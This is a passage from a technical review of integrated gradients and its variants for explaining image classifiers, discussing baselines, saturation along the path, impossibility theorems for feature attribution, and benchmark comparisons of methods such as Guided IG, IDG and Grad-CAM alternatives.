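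Lundstrom and colleagues note that a hidden unit's value may rise and fall as the input moves along the line. The unit can therefore have non-zero conductance even if its value is the same at the baseline and the input. Under IG, an input feature with the same value at both points gets zero attribution.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs with GoogLeNet, an image classifier whose hidden layers contain 5,484 filters. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places. They had to remove an average of only 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance to change the predicted label. They also measured how much the logit fell when they removed a single filter. This fall correlated more strongly with the gradient multiplied by the filter's activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79).

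They had expected this test to favour the gradient, because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. Both methods would also miss a filter that another filter duplicates. In a different test, they trained small classifiers to distinguish five classes using only the filters that each method ranked highest. Over four sets of classes, accuracy with five filters was 68.9% when conductance chose them and 56.9% when gradient times activation did. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

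### Does IG find the right pixels?

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues compared IG with plain gradients on GoogLeNet, using a black image as the baseline. They chose 100 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object, the box covered less than two-thirds of the picture, and blacking it out significantly lowered the model's score. They then measured the share of each method's attribution that fell inside the box. IG put a larger share there than the gradients did on 82 of the 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points.

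They also blacked out the 5,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, about 10% of the image, in batches of 100. Across 150 random images, the score fell further when they followed IG's ranking.

Sundararajan and colleagues had doubts about both tests. A partly blacked-out image may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score could fall just because the image looks strange. And a network may legitimately use the surroundings of an object, as when IG highlighted the leaf under a cabbage butterfly. In the end they relied largely on inspecting the maps, which they admitted was subjective and open to cherry-picking. They said they turned to axioms because testing was difficult.

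The comparison also has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. IG multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's value, but the plain gradient has no such factor. Blacking out a pixel that is already dark changes little, and IG gives such pixels low scores because of the multiplication. Some of its advantage in the removal test may therefore come from the multiplication. A comparison with gradient × input would have separated this effect from the effect of averaging gradients along the path.

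IG also helped uncover a flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a biological target. Several carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. The network had too few layers to tell them apart. This is good evidence that the scores reflected the model, though plain gradients would probably also have been identical for those atoms.

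### When the baseline is flat too

IG recovers credit only if the path leaves the flat region. In the one-ReLU example with x = 2, the score is 1 for a baseline of 0, 0.5 for a baseline of 0.5, and 0 for any baseline of 1 or more. Raskutti and colleagues prove more generally that a feature gets a score of zero if the function doesn't vary with it along the path. The error check doesn't detect this, because the scores add up to zero and the change in the output is also zero. Before trusting a map of zeros, an analyst should therefore check that the output at the baseline differs from the output at the input.

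Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or random noise. A low score isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, traces of it would appear in the map. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical encoding, even though no real word has that encoding.

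With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, even if the network recognised a blackbird by its colour. Lundstrom and colleagues mention two possible remedies: averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, or averaging over many training images used as baselines. The averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines.

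Even with a good baseline, the scores describe only the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model computes x₁ − x₂. With a baseline of zeros, IG gives x₂ a score of −x₂. This score is right because the model uses x₂, but it would mislead a scientist looking for causes of the signal.

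### What a complete attribution cannot say about small changes

A distant baseline also means that IG explains the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and at the input, rather than the effect of a small change to the input. With a baseline of zero, the loan applicant who earns $100,000 gets a large IG score for income, but this doesn't mean that earning more would help, because the lender's model ignores income above $60,000.

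*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including IG and the SHAP family of methods, which are based on Shapley values. These four single-feature models illustrate the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Slope at 2 |
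|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three models have the same score, but a slight increase in x leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. The fourth has a score of zero even though its output is sensitive to x. With only one feature, completeness means the score equals the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, regardless of how the output changes near the input.

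The theorem generalises this to any input, any feature, any small interval around the feature's value, and any baseline that lies at least partly outside that interval. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any way a model might behave within the interval, such as rising or falling, and for any score, there is a model that behaves that way and gets that score. They build it by leaving the function unchanged inside the interval and adjusting it between the interval and the baseline. ReLU networks are flexible enough to represent such functions. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling two such behaviours apart.

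The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as IG does. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. For a small enough change, the plain gradient accurately describes the model's local behaviour.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than it implies. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tables,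 but on the images every method was close to guessing.

So the experiments don't show that gradients are a safe replacement. With much smaller changes, the computed output sometimes stayed the same, which Bilodeau and colleagues attribute to the limits of computer arithmetic. Saturation would look the same, though they did not investigate it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores for each feature can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude instead that users should decide exactly what they want to know before choosing a method. That advice is compatible with IG, which was designed to divide up the change in output from a baseline, and completeness is a sensible requirement for that task.

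For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose ten pixels of an X-ray contain a watermark, and a hospital wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach would not work for all the pixels of an image at once.

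## Do flat stretches of the path distort the result?

Integrated gradients averages gradients along the whole path, including stretches where the output has already levelled off. In image classifiers, these flat stretches can contribute more to the attribution map than the stretch where the output rises, and much of their contribution looks like noise. Researchers have tried to fix this by shortening, reweighting or rerouting the path. Their own tests mostly show gains, but other groups' tests are less consistent, and each fix gives up some property of integrated gradients.

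### The flat part can outweigh the rest

Miglani and colleagues split the path where the class's logit first reaches 90% of its total rise. Left IG integrates from the baseline to that point, and right IG integrates from there to the input. The two add up to ordinary IG. By completeness, the left scores sum to 90% of the change in the output and the right scores sum to the other 10%.

They computed both parts for 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They measured each part's size by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores, so that positive and negative scores wouldn't cancel. On average, the right part's norm was 2.48 times the left part's for the classifier Inception-v3, 1.77 times for ResNet-50 and 1.73 times for VGG-19. With the split at 99% of the rise, the ratios were 1.57, 1.05 and 0.76.

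The gradient was largest where the logit climbed, but it stayed well above zero afterwards, and the flat stretch was usually the longer one. The two parts also had different patterns. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was low:

| Classifier | Left and right | Left and whole | Right and whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
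| ResNet-50 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

An ordinary IG map therefore resembles its flat part more than the part where the logit made most of its rise.

### A flat path can have a steep gradient

A small function shows how scores that nearly cancel can still dominate a map:

f = min(x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃

On the straight line from a baseline of zeros to the input (4, 1, 1), x₂ and x₃ are always equal, so their terms cancel. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of the path and then stays at 1.

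| Part of the path | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up to 90% of the rise | 0.9 | 0.675 | −0.675 | 0.9 | 1.31 |
| Right | 0.1 | 2.325 | −2.325 | 0.1 | 3.29 |
| Whole | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 4.36 |

The right part accounts for a tenth of the rise, but its norm is 2.5 times the left part's. In the whole map, x₁ has the smallest score even though it alone accounts for the net change.

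On the flat stretch the gradient is (0, 3, −3), which is far from zero. The output stays constant because the path moves x₂ and x₃ together and their effects cancel. The gradient is perpendicular to the path. So the output can be constant along a path that isn't in a flat region, where the gradient would be near zero. Large gradients cause the problem here, whereas gradient × input fails under saturation because the gradient is too small.

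*Guided Integrated Gradients* shows the same thing in a real photograph. Over the last 70% of the path, the output's slope along the path was close to zero, but the gradient's norm stayed high. The model's prediction can be much higher or lower at points very near the path than on it, which makes the gradient large even though the path doesn't pass through those points.

Large scores from a flat stretch can be accurate. In the function above, setting x₂ alone to zero lowers the output by 3, which matches its IG score. But if we replace 3x₂ − 3x₃ with 0.01 · sin(300(x₂ − x₃)), the gradient on the path stays the same. IG uses only gradients on the path, so it again gives 3 and −3, although changing x₂ alone can now move the output by at most 0.01. An analyst has to test the model away from the path to find out whether the scores are misleading.

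Miglani and colleagues tested each ranking by removing pixels from the image, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. They measured the area between the two output curves, which is larger when the ranking is better. They also added slight noise to each image and measured the largest relative change in the importance scores, where a smaller change is better.

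| Classifier | Removal: left | Removal: right | Removal: whole | Change under noise: left | Change under noise: right | Change under noise: whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| VGG-19 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The right part did worse on both tests for all three classifiers, and adding it to the left part made the ranking worse. Its removal scores were still above zero, so it contained some useful information. The test may also favour the left part, because it replaced pixels with the value IG used as its baseline, and the left part's gradients come from faint images close to that baseline.

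### Cutting the path short or changing its weights

The simplest fix is Split IG, which keeps only the left part. Its scores add up to 90% of the change, so it still approximately satisfies completeness. In the example it ranks x₁ first, but x₂ and x₃ still get opposing scores. This is because the gradient already points partly across the path while the output is rising. Its scores are closer to the features' real effects for the version with the sine, but further away for the original function, because x₂ gets 0.675 for an effect of 3. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradient along the path, and comparing Split IG with ordinary IG when the flat stretch contributes a lot.

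Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a weight. If F(α) is the output at point α on the straight line, the score is

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · F′(α) dα

The weight F′(α) is the output's slope along the path, so gradients get zero weight where the output is flat and the most weight where it rises fastest. The method also samples the steep stretch more densely. It first runs the model at evenly spaced points, then divides the gradient computations among the intervals between them in proportion to how much the output rises in each.

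On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, IDG beat IG, Split IG and Guided IG on every test. The insertion score measures how quickly the prediction recovers as pixels are restored to a blurred image, most important first. For the classifier ResNet-101, it was 0.592 for IDG, 0.535 for Split IG and 0.498 for IG. The deletion score measures how slowly the prediction falls as pixels are blacked out, so lower is better. It was 0.108 for IDG and 0.181 for IG. In a separate comparison with the same classifier, the weights alone raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and denser sampling raised it further to 0.586, so sampling accounted for more than half of the gain.

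The weights break completeness because, by the formula, IDG's scores add up to the integral of F′(α)², not to the change in the output. Walker and colleagues argue that IDG keeps IG's axioms when the output never falls along the path, but completeness can fail even then. In the one-ReLU example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 gives a slope of 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest. The IDG score is therefore 4 × 0.5 = 2, although the output rises by only 1. At x = 10 the score is 10 for the same rise. Rescaling all the scores would restore the right total without changing their order. If the output falls somewhere on the path, the weight there also becomes negative and reverses the sign of the gradients.

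A more recent weighting works in the opposite direction. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average IG over baselines drawn from the straight-line path. They prove that this is equivalent to weighting the gradients along the path. If the draws are uniform, the weight is α, so gradients near the input count most, and the path is usually flat there when the output is saturated. In the one-ReLU example, the score falls from 1 to 0.25 with x = 2, and to 0.05 with x = 10.

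Kamalov and colleagues show that uniform draws cut the variance caused by gradient noise to a third. But the weights average one half, so a feature with a constant gradient loses half its score. If the noise is independent at each point, the noise relative to that score rises by about 15%. The method may help where gradients near the baseline are unreliable, but it worsens the loss of credit under saturation.

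### Taking a path around steep gradients

Guided IG keeps the baseline and the input but changes the order in which features move. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients among those that haven't reached their final values, and moves only those, usually the lowest 10%. Pixels therefore tend to move while the output is insensitive to them, so they collect little credit from passing steep spots. (Sarpong and Commey describe the path as following the largest derivative, which is the reverse of the published rule.)

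An example is f = x₁ + 12x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Here x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 0 or 1, but a strong effect in between. IG moves both features together and gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. Guided IG moves x₂ first, because its gradient is zero, and then moves x₁. This gives scores of 1 and 0, which match how much the output drops when each feature alone is reset to 0.

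The same rule can bring back the original fault when features are redundant. Take y = min(1, i₁ + 2i₂), where either feature alone can raise the output from 0 to 1. Guided IG moves i₁ first because its gradient is smaller, so i₁ gets all the credit. The output is already flat when i₂ moves, so i₂ gets zero despite its larger weight. IG gives 1/3 to i₁ and 2/3 to i₂.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* tested the method against regions that people had marked in images. The score was the probability that a pixel inside the region ranks above one outside it. For one ImageNet classifier, the score rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with Guided IG. On 165 retina photographs, however, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. An unconstrained path can apparently do worse than a straight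 one, and the best amount of freedom varied with the images.

Guided IG keeps completeness and symmetry, but it can break linearity because its path depends on the model. It also has to compute its steps one after another, while ordinary IG can process many points at once.

### Changing the baseline along with the path

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) derives both the path and the baseline from the model. The method changes the input step by step to make the model's internal representation of it more like that of a reference image from another class. The altered images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. The prediction for the original class falls quickly along this path, so the path soon leaves the flat region.

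Zhuo and Ge use the example max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ is always greater than x₂ − 1, so IG gives x₂ no credit. The IG² path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, where the two terms are equal, and then lowers both features until it reaches (0, 1), so x₂ gets some credit. They consider this more intuitive, but x₂ resembles an unused backup here. Removing x₂ leaves the output at 3, while removing x₁ lowers it only to 2 because x₂ − 1 then determines the output.

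In Zhuo and Ge's ImageNet tests, the insertion score rose from 0.476 for IG to 0.656 for IG², and the deletion score improved from 0.205 to 0.115. IG with a straight path, averaged over real images as baselines, had a deletion score of 0.116, so that gain did not require the new path. Its insertion score was only 0.557, so the full IG² design still did better on that measure. On a task of sorting written questions by type, IG² barely improved on IG, scoring 0.942 compared with 0.937.

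IG² satisfies completeness relative to its own baseline, so its scores explain a different change in the output than IG's scores do. Its path also depends on a hidden layer, so unlike IG, it lacks implementation invariance, and it preserves symmetry between two features only if that layer treats them alike.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the baseline by the model's prediction instead. Their method changes the image to make the model give every class nearly the same probability, following the shortest route from the original probabilities to equal ones under a standard measure of distance. It also smooths the changes across neighbouring pixels. The scores add up to the change in the logit between the input and the final image, even if that image doesn't produce equal probabilities. FRInGe took about 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

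### Can a path rule out cancellation?

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* proposes a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, meant to prevent large opposing scores. It requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the size of the change in the output. The motivating example is a small classifier whose output is nearly flat except at the boundary between two classes. IG gave very different scores to points in the same flat region because some of its straight-line paths crossed more of the steep region than others. The paper's method, Geodesic IG, looks for a path that avoids steep gradients.

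The paper presents a proof that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is the shortest one under a distance based on the model's gradients. A linear function is a counterexample. For f = x₁ + 3x₂ − 3x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 1, 1), every path gives scores of 1, 3 and −3. Their absolute values add up to 7, while the output changes by 1, so no path can satisfy the axiom. Satisfying it would not be desirable here either, because x₃ lowers the output.

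Geodesic IG may still help in practice. On 100 photographs, masking the pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than masking those IG ranked highest (0.27 against 0.21, averaged over the amount masked). Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, and IG took about one second. Gradient × input also scored 0.21, so integrating along the straight line brought no gain over it on this test.

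*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids steep regions without using the model to choose the path. Singular value decomposition splits the difference between the image and the baseline into layers of decreasing strength. The path adds the strongest layers first, so a photograph's broad structure tends to appear before fine texture and noise. The method is only about 16% slower than IG and keeps completeness. But two pixels with the same final value can take different values along the path, so interchangeable features may get unequal scores. In a pilot test on text, the method came close to IG only when its path was made nearly straight.

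The repairs give up different properties:

| Method | What the scores add up to | Preserves symmetry | Path and weights independent of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split IG | 90% of IG's total | yes | no, the cut-off varies |
| IDG | a total that can differ from the output's change | yes | no, the weights vary |
| Path-Sampled IG | change from the average output on the path | yes | yes |
| Guided IG | whole change | yes | no |
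| IG² | change from its own baseline | only if the hidden layer does too | no |
| Geodesic IG | whole change, if the path reaches both ends | not guaranteed | no |
| Spectral IG | whole change | not in general | yes |
| FRInGe | change from the image it reaches | not guaranteed | no |

### Do the gains hold up in other tests?

Martino and Tschiatschek retested several older repairs, as did Kim and colleagues. The table shows their results for the classifier ResNet-18. The first column shows an insertion score on ImageNet, and the others show the insertion score minus the deletion score. Higher is better in every column. Blur IG, a method from 2020, follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one.

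| Method | ImageNet, Martino and Tschiatschek | ImageNet, Kim and colleagues | Pet breeds, Kim and colleagues | Flowers, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.415 | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | 0.448 | 0.251 | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| IG² | 0.369 | 0.182 | 0.382 | 0.019 |
| Blur IG | 0.563 | 0.312 | 0.546 | 0.263 |
| Spectral IG | not tested | 0.342 | 0.521 | 0.253 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

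Guided IG beat IG on ImageNet in both studies but not on the pet breeds. IG² did worse than IG in one ImageNet test, slightly better in the other, and very badly on flowers. Kim and colleagues picked its reference images at random, which may have hurt it, but that would mean the method is sensitive to the choice of reference. Neither study includes Split IG or IDG, so the evidence for those two comes mainly from their designers.

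Insertion and deletion tests also need a baseline, because they must replace missing pixels with something. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur IG may score best on their tests partly because the tests blur missing pixels, much as Blur IG's path does. A test that fills missing pixels with black could similarly favour a method with a black baseline. Researchers would need to repeat the comparisons with several kinds of replacement to settle this.

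These tests also use only the order of the scores. On Inception-v3, Martino and Tschiatschek's version of Geodesic IG ranked pixels slightly better than IG, with an insertion score of 0.668 against 0.647. But when the scores were used to predict the effect of small random noise on the logit, its average squared error was 4,760, compared with 0.032 for IG. Neither method is designed for that prediction, but the result shows that scores can be badly scaled and still rank pixels well. FRInGe had the best average on five of six classifiers in a test that also checks whether the size of the scores matches the gain in confidence. It was tuned on some of the same images used to evaluate it, so this result may be somewhat optimistic.

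Kim and colleagues also removed the pixels that each method ranked highest from small photographs and trained new classifiers on what was left. After they removed half the pixels by Spectral IG's ranking, accuracy fell to about 30%, the lowest for any method. Retraining reduces the problem of unfamiliar, damaged images, but it measures which pixels are useful to a new model, not which ones the original model used. In another test, they checked whether high scores fell on the labelled object. Spectral IG did best on most measures, but a classifier can legitimately rely on the background.

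*Guided Integrated Gradients* tests attribution methods without removing pixels, using loops that start at an image, pass through random points and return to it. Averaged over all such loops, every feature's score is zero, so any nonzero average counts as error. Across 10,000 loops for each of three classifiers, Guided IG's mean squared error was roughly a quarter of IG's. But the test doesn't adjust for the overall size of the scores, so a method that always returned zero would get a perfect result. Artificial images with known relevant patches, like those of Khakzar and colleagues, would better test whether removing the flat part's noise also removes credit that features deserve.

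## How often are image classifiers and other non-language networks saturated?

In four well-known image classifiers, the output rises quickly as a photograph fades in from a blank baseline, then levels off. A network that screens molecules levels off only near the end of a similar path, and the evidence on handwritten digits is ambiguous. A classifier may level off early just because it ignores brightness, so these results don't show how often important features get tiny gradients.

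### What researchers have measured

The simplest measure is the number of gradient entries that are exactly zero. Croce and Hein found zeros almost everywhere in one classifier of small photographs, but rounding in the softmax had erased gradients that could still be computed from the logits. An exact zero can also mean that the output doesn't depend on a value. ViT-B/16 is an image classifier built as a transformer, the design behind most language models. It computes its output from a single position called the class token, so the final layer's values for the image patches get no gradient. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, therefore had to use an earlier point in the network to compute Grad-CAM maps.

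The size of the gradient is more informative, but each published plot covers only one photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the average pixel gradient for a photograph of a reflex camera was nearly zero close to full brightness. Miglani and colleagues plotted the gradient's norm for a photograph of a harvester, and it stayed well above zero after the output had levelled off. The choice of output may explain part of this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues took the gradient of a probability, which was 0.9938 for the camera. At that probability, the softmax multiplies the gradient by about 0.006, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5. Miglani and colleagues took the gradient of a logit, which is computed before the softmax.

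Most figures on how common saturation is come from a different measurement, in which researchers track the output along a path from a baseline to the input and record where it levels off. Other researchers compare gradient × input with integrated gradients (IG) and use their agreement or disagreement to infer whether the network saturates.

### How early the output levels off

Sundararajan and colleagues brightened 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs from black in steps and ran GoogLeNet on each step. The probability of the winning class levelled off for every image, and for most by about a fifth of full brightness. This also happened for images whose final probability was well below 1, where the softmax has less of a flattening effect. The logits and hidden layers levelled off too.

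Miglani and colleagues measured the same effect more precisely in 2,500 photographs. They recorded the point on the path where the labelled class's logit first reached 90%, 95% or 99% of its total rise. The last column below is a rough calculation from their averages. It relies on the output's slope along the path being equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its difference from the baseline.

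| Classifier | 90% of the rise | 95% of the rise | 99% of the rise | Average sum of gradient × difference after the 90% point, as a share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 0.355 | 0.493 | 14% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.606 | 16% |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 0.602 | 0.759 | 20% |
| A logit that rises steadily | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 100% |

The last 10% of the rise in Inception-v3's output takes up 72% of the path. Gradients from that stretch sum to only about a seventh of the change they should account for. VGG-19 levels off much later, so one classifier's figure is a poor guide to another's.

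These averages don't show how much the photographs differed. The 90% point is only the first point where the logit gets that high, and the logit may fluctuate afterwards. The two studies also used different paths. In Miglani and colleagues' image encoding, the baseline of zero is grey, so their photographs gained contrast along the path as well as changing in brightness.

Walker and colleagues show a similar curve for one ImageNet photograph, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. They use it to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how common such curves are.

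The molecule-screening network behaved differently. Sundararajan and colleagues described each molecule by its atoms and pairs of atoms, scaled those features up from zero, and tracked the predicted probability that the molecule was active against a target. For 25 active molecules (the caption of their plot gives 20), the output was flat only over the last tenth of the path. The gradient at the actual molecule was still a poor summary because the total gradient varied a lot along the path.

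### Does an early plateau mean that the features are saturated?

A good classifier should give nearly the same output when a photograph of a dog is dimmed to half brightness, because it still shows a dog. Sundararajan and colleagues expected GoogLeNet to be robust to such changes, since its training images presumably included some dark ones. The molecule network was never trained on half a carbon atom. This may be why it levelled off so late, although the two networks differ in many other ways.

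The objection matters because dimming changes every pixel at once. GoogLeNet's input contains 150,528 numbers, and the brightness curve tests only one direction in that space. Two small models show how much it can miss. Both have a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 1):

ratio = x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 0.1)

capped sum = min(1, 1.25(x₁ + x₂))

| | Ratio | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|
| Output at full brightness | 0.73 | 1 |
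| Point on the path where 90% of the rise is complete | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradients for x₁ and x₂ | 0.065 and −0.178 | 0 and 0 |
| Output with x₁ removed | 0 | 1 |
| Output with x₂ removed | 0.97 | 1 |
| Output with both removed | 0 | 0 |

By the 90% measure, the two models level off equally early, but only the capped sum is saturated at the input. The ratio depends on the balance between its features, so changing either one alone clearly affects the output, even though dimming both together changes it little.

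The bottom rows of the table suggest a way to tell the two cases apart. Researchers could take photographs whose output levels off early, keep them at full brightness, and remove the important regions one at a time and then together. If the regions are redundant, removing any one of them will change the output little, but removing all of them will change it a lot. If the classifier is only insensitive to brightness, removing one region should be enough to change the output.

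Dimming a single region would be a gentler test than blacking it out. Reducing x₁ alone to 18% of its value lowers the ratio from 0.73 to 0.33 but leaves the capped sum at 1. Recomputing the curves along a different path would also help, such as Kim and colleagues' path, which adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. If a plateau appears only when all the pixels brighten together, the network is probably just insensitive to brightness.

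Ancona and colleagues provide some evidence that nearby pixels can be redundant. When they covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject. They also tested a sigmoid digit classifier on an image of a zero. IG gave a lot of credit to the empty space in the middle of the digit, but removing one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. The single-pixel ranking changed the output faster at first, but IG's ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that each centre pixel matters little while its neighbours are still there, but removing several lowers the score.

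Redundant features behave this way, but two images aren't enough to show how common it is. Khakzar and colleagues' images with two sufficient patches can't show it either, because the researchers created the redundancy deliberately.

### What agreement between attribution methods shows

Shrikumar and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They then took 1,000 images of a digit such as 8 and tried to turn each into another digit, such as 3 or 6, by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image. They erased the pixels that an attribution method scored highest for the original digit relative to the target, and measured how much the log-odds between the two digits changed.

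Integrated gradients (IG) did about as well as gradient × input, and using 10 steps instead of 5 made no real difference. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. If gradients at the input were missing important pixels, averaging gradients over a path should have found them.

The MNIST result is good evidence that saturation rarely spoils the ranking in that network, but it doesn't show that the gradients were a normal size. The test uses only the order of the scores, and a flat unit shared by all the features doesn't change that order. Both methods also give zero to the black background, so they can only choose among the pixels of the digit. Raskutti and colleagues found nearly blank maps for confidently classified digits, which shows that saturation does occur on this kind of task.

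Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found the same kind of agreement in Swin-T, a small vision transformer, where IG and gradient × input performed similarly. They interpreted it the opposite way, as a sign of a long plateau. This is plausible, because if most of the path is flat, most of the gradients that IG averages may resemble the gradient at the input. In Miglani and colleagues' classifiers, the ordinary IG map did resemble the map from the plateau more than the map from the rise.

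The earlier example min(x₁, 1) + 3x₂ − 3x₃ shows how this can happen. At the input (4, 1, 1), gradient × input gives scores of 0, 3 and −3, and IG with a baseline of zeros gives 1, 3 and −3. The two maps are almost identical, even though x₁ is saturated and gradient × input gives it a score of 0.

So the methods can agree either because a network is nearly linear or because it is flat for most of the path. The earlier check on totals would help distinguish these cases. In this example, gradient × input adds up to 0 while the output rises by 1, whereas in a linear network the two would match.

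Ancona and colleagues compared the methods using a measure that partly accounts for the size of the scores. They picked 100 random sets of n features, added up the scores in each set, and calculated how well these sums correlated with the change in the output from removing each set. They repeated this for n from one up to about 80% of the features, averaging over a thousand inputs per dataset. Their image networks included digit classifiers with four activation functions, a classifier of small photographs and Inception-v3.

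Gradient × input did surprisingly well in some of the digit networks. In one fully connected network with tanh units, it matched the effects of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did. Ancona and colleagues concluded that the gradient at the input was close to the average gradient as a pixel moves to zero. So a network can use a saturating activation function, such as tanh, without its output being saturated on typical inputs.

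On Inception-v3, all the gradient-based methods, including IG, often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong. Since IG also made these errors, a flat output near the input can't fully explain them. The test uses a correlation, so it would miss gradients that had all shrunk by the same factor.

### Class activation maps that avoid gradients

Saturation has also motivated alternatives to Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. Each feature map records where the network detected some pattern. If the gradients for a map are close to zero, it gets almost no weight, even if it is important.

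Desai and Ramaswamy introduced Ablation-CAM in 2020, arguing that saturation makes Grad-CAM unreliable for very confident predictions. Their method sets one feature map to zero, reruns the rest of the network, and weights the map by the fraction of the class score lost. Wang and colleagues made a similar argument for Score-CAM the same year, citing the flat regions of sigmoids and ReLUs and the noise in gradients. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the image's size, masks the image with it, and weights the map by the masked image's score.

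How far the argument applies depends on the layers between the feature maps and the output. In ResNet-50, the logit is a weighted sum of the average values of the last layer's feature maps. The gradient for each map is therefore proportional to a fixed weight and can't saturate, however confident the prediction is. If a map has a weight of 2 and an average value of 0.5, removing it lowers the logit by exactly 1. Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM still produce different heatmaps for ResNet-50, but only because Ablation-CAM also takes each feature map's average value into account. In VGG-19, there are more ReLU layers between the last feature maps and the logit, so the gradient can saturate.

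Avoiding gradients doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. Like occlusion, Ablation-CAM gives each of two redundant feature maps a weight of zero. Score-CAM tests each map on its own, so it can give weight to both, but it can miss maps that the network needs together.

Khakzar and colleagues' images with two patches, each sufficient on its own, would be a natural test for Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, but the study didn't include either method. Grad-CAM tended to credit both patches, while Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradient separately at each location, tended to favour one of them, with a correlation of −0.571. So two gradient-based methods can handle redundancy very differently.

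### Vision transformers and other recent classifiers

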